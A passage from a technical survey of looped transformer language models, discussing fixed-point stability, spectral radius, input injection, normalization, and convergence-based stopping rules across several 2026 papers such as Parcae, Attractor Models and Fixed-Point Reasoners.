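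A larger a also slows convergence. Layer normalization removes any constant added to all channels of a token, so such a shift does not change the output of R, and each iteration of the loop multiplies the shift by a. The spectral radius of D is therefore at least a.

### Input injection and normalization in trained models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the states of four trained models through 128 loops on 256 mathematics problems. The states settled quickly in Parcae, Huginn-0125 and a Llama model that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop. They kept drifting in Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that receives the input only at the start. The paper measured each state's distance from the state after 128 loops. This distance reaches zero by definition, so the evidence for convergence is how early it levels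 off.

They also computed ρ(A) for retrofitted models and found 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo-2. They report 0.24 for Huginn, but the linear formula does not apply to that model because it normalizes the state itself. All these values describe A, not D. Ordinary training can therefore keep the linear part stable without a constraint, but these results do not prove that the full loops have stable fixed points.

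Blayney and colleagues ran 12-layer loops with random weights to test the design separately from training. No design was stable unless it received the input in every loop. Most were stable when they did, but the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers was not.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves why a loop needs the input at every step. Without repeated input, the equation f(z) = z is the same for every input and has as many unknowns as equations. So for almost all weights, its solutions are isolated points, and the input can only determine which of them the loop reaches. If ρ(D) < 1 at that point, the effect of a small change in the input also dies out exponentially. When f depends on x, the equilibrium can move continuously with the input. When loops were trained on running sums of 32 bits and tested on 512, every loop without repeated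 input had zero accuracy, while the best loops with repeated input solved almost every case.

Normalizing the state at the end of each loop helped further. In Labovich's sudoku models with such normalization, every state that converged had ρ(D) < 1, and leaving the normalization's own derivative out of D raised the spectral radius substantially. The best normalized models beat the best unnormalized ones by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess. Normalization divides by the spread of a state's values, which shrinks differences between states when the spread is large and enlarges them when it is small. Sato and Iiduka had to remove this kind of division to get a guarantee, because a bound over all states has to allow for the enlargement. A trained loop may never come near the states where it happens.

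Blayney and colleagues also varied stability directly. They replaced A in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single fixed number and trained the model with 8 loops on average and at most 16. When the number was 1, the state kept growing beyond 16 loops and perplexity rose. When it was 0.25, both remained steady up to 128 loops.

### Solving for the end of the loop

If a loop converges anyway, a solver can look for its limit directly. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) does this with Attractor Models. An ordinary transformer produces an initial output, and a smaller block refines it with Anderson acceleration until the residual is small. The block also receives the initial output at every step. In models with 60 million parameters, 99.7 percent of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 12.4 percent when the initial output served only as the starting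 state and 71.3 percent in a model whose solver started from zero.

These are measurements, and nothing in the architecture guarantees convergence. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that training discourages instability, because the implicit gradient contains (I − D)⁻¹, which becomes ill-conditioned as contraction is lost. But their language models train with an approximation that replaces this inverse with the identity, so the argument does not apply to those models. Even the exact inverse fails to exist only if D has an eigenvalue of 1. An eigenvalue of −2 would make the iteration unstable but leave the inverse well defined. The approximation is still a good choice in practice, because the full gradient lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and took 4.8 times the memory.

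With 770 million parameters, the Attractor Model had a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer. Across sizes, it needed 25 to 31 percent less training computation than Parcae. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters had a lower validation perplexity (11.95) but did worse on two of the other three measures, so the paper's claim that the Attractor Model outperforms it is only partly right.

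After training, reading the prediction directly from the proposal gave almost the same quality as solving for the equilibrium. The fixed point then serves mainly as a training target. Without the solver at run time, the network is a feedforward transformer, so its output is unique whether or not the fixed point is.

### Convergence as a signal to stop

Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, use convergence to decide how many loops each input needs. Their model, FPRM, multiplies the old state by a learned factor α between loops and adds the input again. They prove that its state stays bounded if the scaling factors within the block and between loops are below 1. They also prove that the loop is a contraction if α times the Lipschitz constant of the block is below 1, but training does not enforce this condition. For some inputs the state oscillated without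 settling, which could not happen if the loop were a contraction.

To suppress the oscillation, FPRM replaces f(z) with ηf(z) + (1 − η)z, the same averaging that made the monotone networks converge. This changes each eigenvalue λ of D to 1 − η(1 − λ). If the real part of λ is below 1, the new eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 for small enough η. For the two-neuron network with W = (0, 4; −4, 0) and both neurons active, the eigenvalues are ±4i, so η must be below 2/17, the limit found earlier. Averaging cannot stabilize a fixed point where D has a real eigenvalue of 1 or more.

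FPRM reduces η whenever the residual stops improving. It halts when the relative residual falls below a tolerance (0.1 in the main comparisons) or when η becomes too small. If it halts because η is too small, it has not converged. Even when the residual meets the tolerance, the distance to a fixed point is unknown, because the error bound for contractions requires a known κ below 1.

The rule works well on the tasks tested. With 7 million parameters, FPRM solved 94.2 percent of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 74.7 percent for TRM, a looped model of the same size. After training on sequences of 32 permutations, FPRM combined 128 permutations with at least 98 percent accuracy, and it used more loops on longer sequences. Movahedi and colleagues also reran the Attractor Model on Sudoku-Extreme and got 71.4 percent instead of the published 91.4, so the published score is uncertain.

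A relative residual can also fall without convergence if a model's state can grow without bound. If the state grows by the same vector in every loop, its relative change after k loops is about 1/k, which drops below 0.1 after ten loops even though the state never settles. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) avoids this effect of scale by solving for the fixed point on a sphere. *Looped Actor* (2026), which adapts FPRM to reinforcement learning, stops when the output distribution stabilizes, whether or not the hidden state has.

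### Whether local stability is enough

For many uses, a model may not need a guarantee over all states. The contraction that Sato and Iiduka built reduced accuracy, and Liu and colleagues' argument about locally Lipschitz models suggests that strong global constraints exclude useful functions. A loop that converges for the inputs it receives can tolerate extra iterations, and a program can check the residual each time.

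A model can also converge to a wrong answer. Buehlmaier trained a small model with 8 loops to copy a symbol across a sequence. Training lowered the spectral radius at the fixed point from 0.84 to about 0.73, but the model answered correctly only within a few loops of the eighth, and its answer became wrong as the state settled. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling is desirable or restrictive for reasoning tasks.

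Local stability describes one fixed point for one input, so it does not rule out other solutions. The neuron z = tanh(2z) from the first section is stable at both of its outer solutions, where the spectral radius is only 0.17, and its output therefore depends on the starting state. Running a loop from several starting states can reveal such cases, but getting the same result each time does not prove that the fixed point is unique. Labovich notes that the local conditions do not determine how large a region each fixed point attracts.

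New inputs are a further risk because D changes with the input. If the same neuron receives an input term b, the spectral radius at its upper solution is still 0.71 when b = −0.5, but that solution disappears at b ≈ −0.53.
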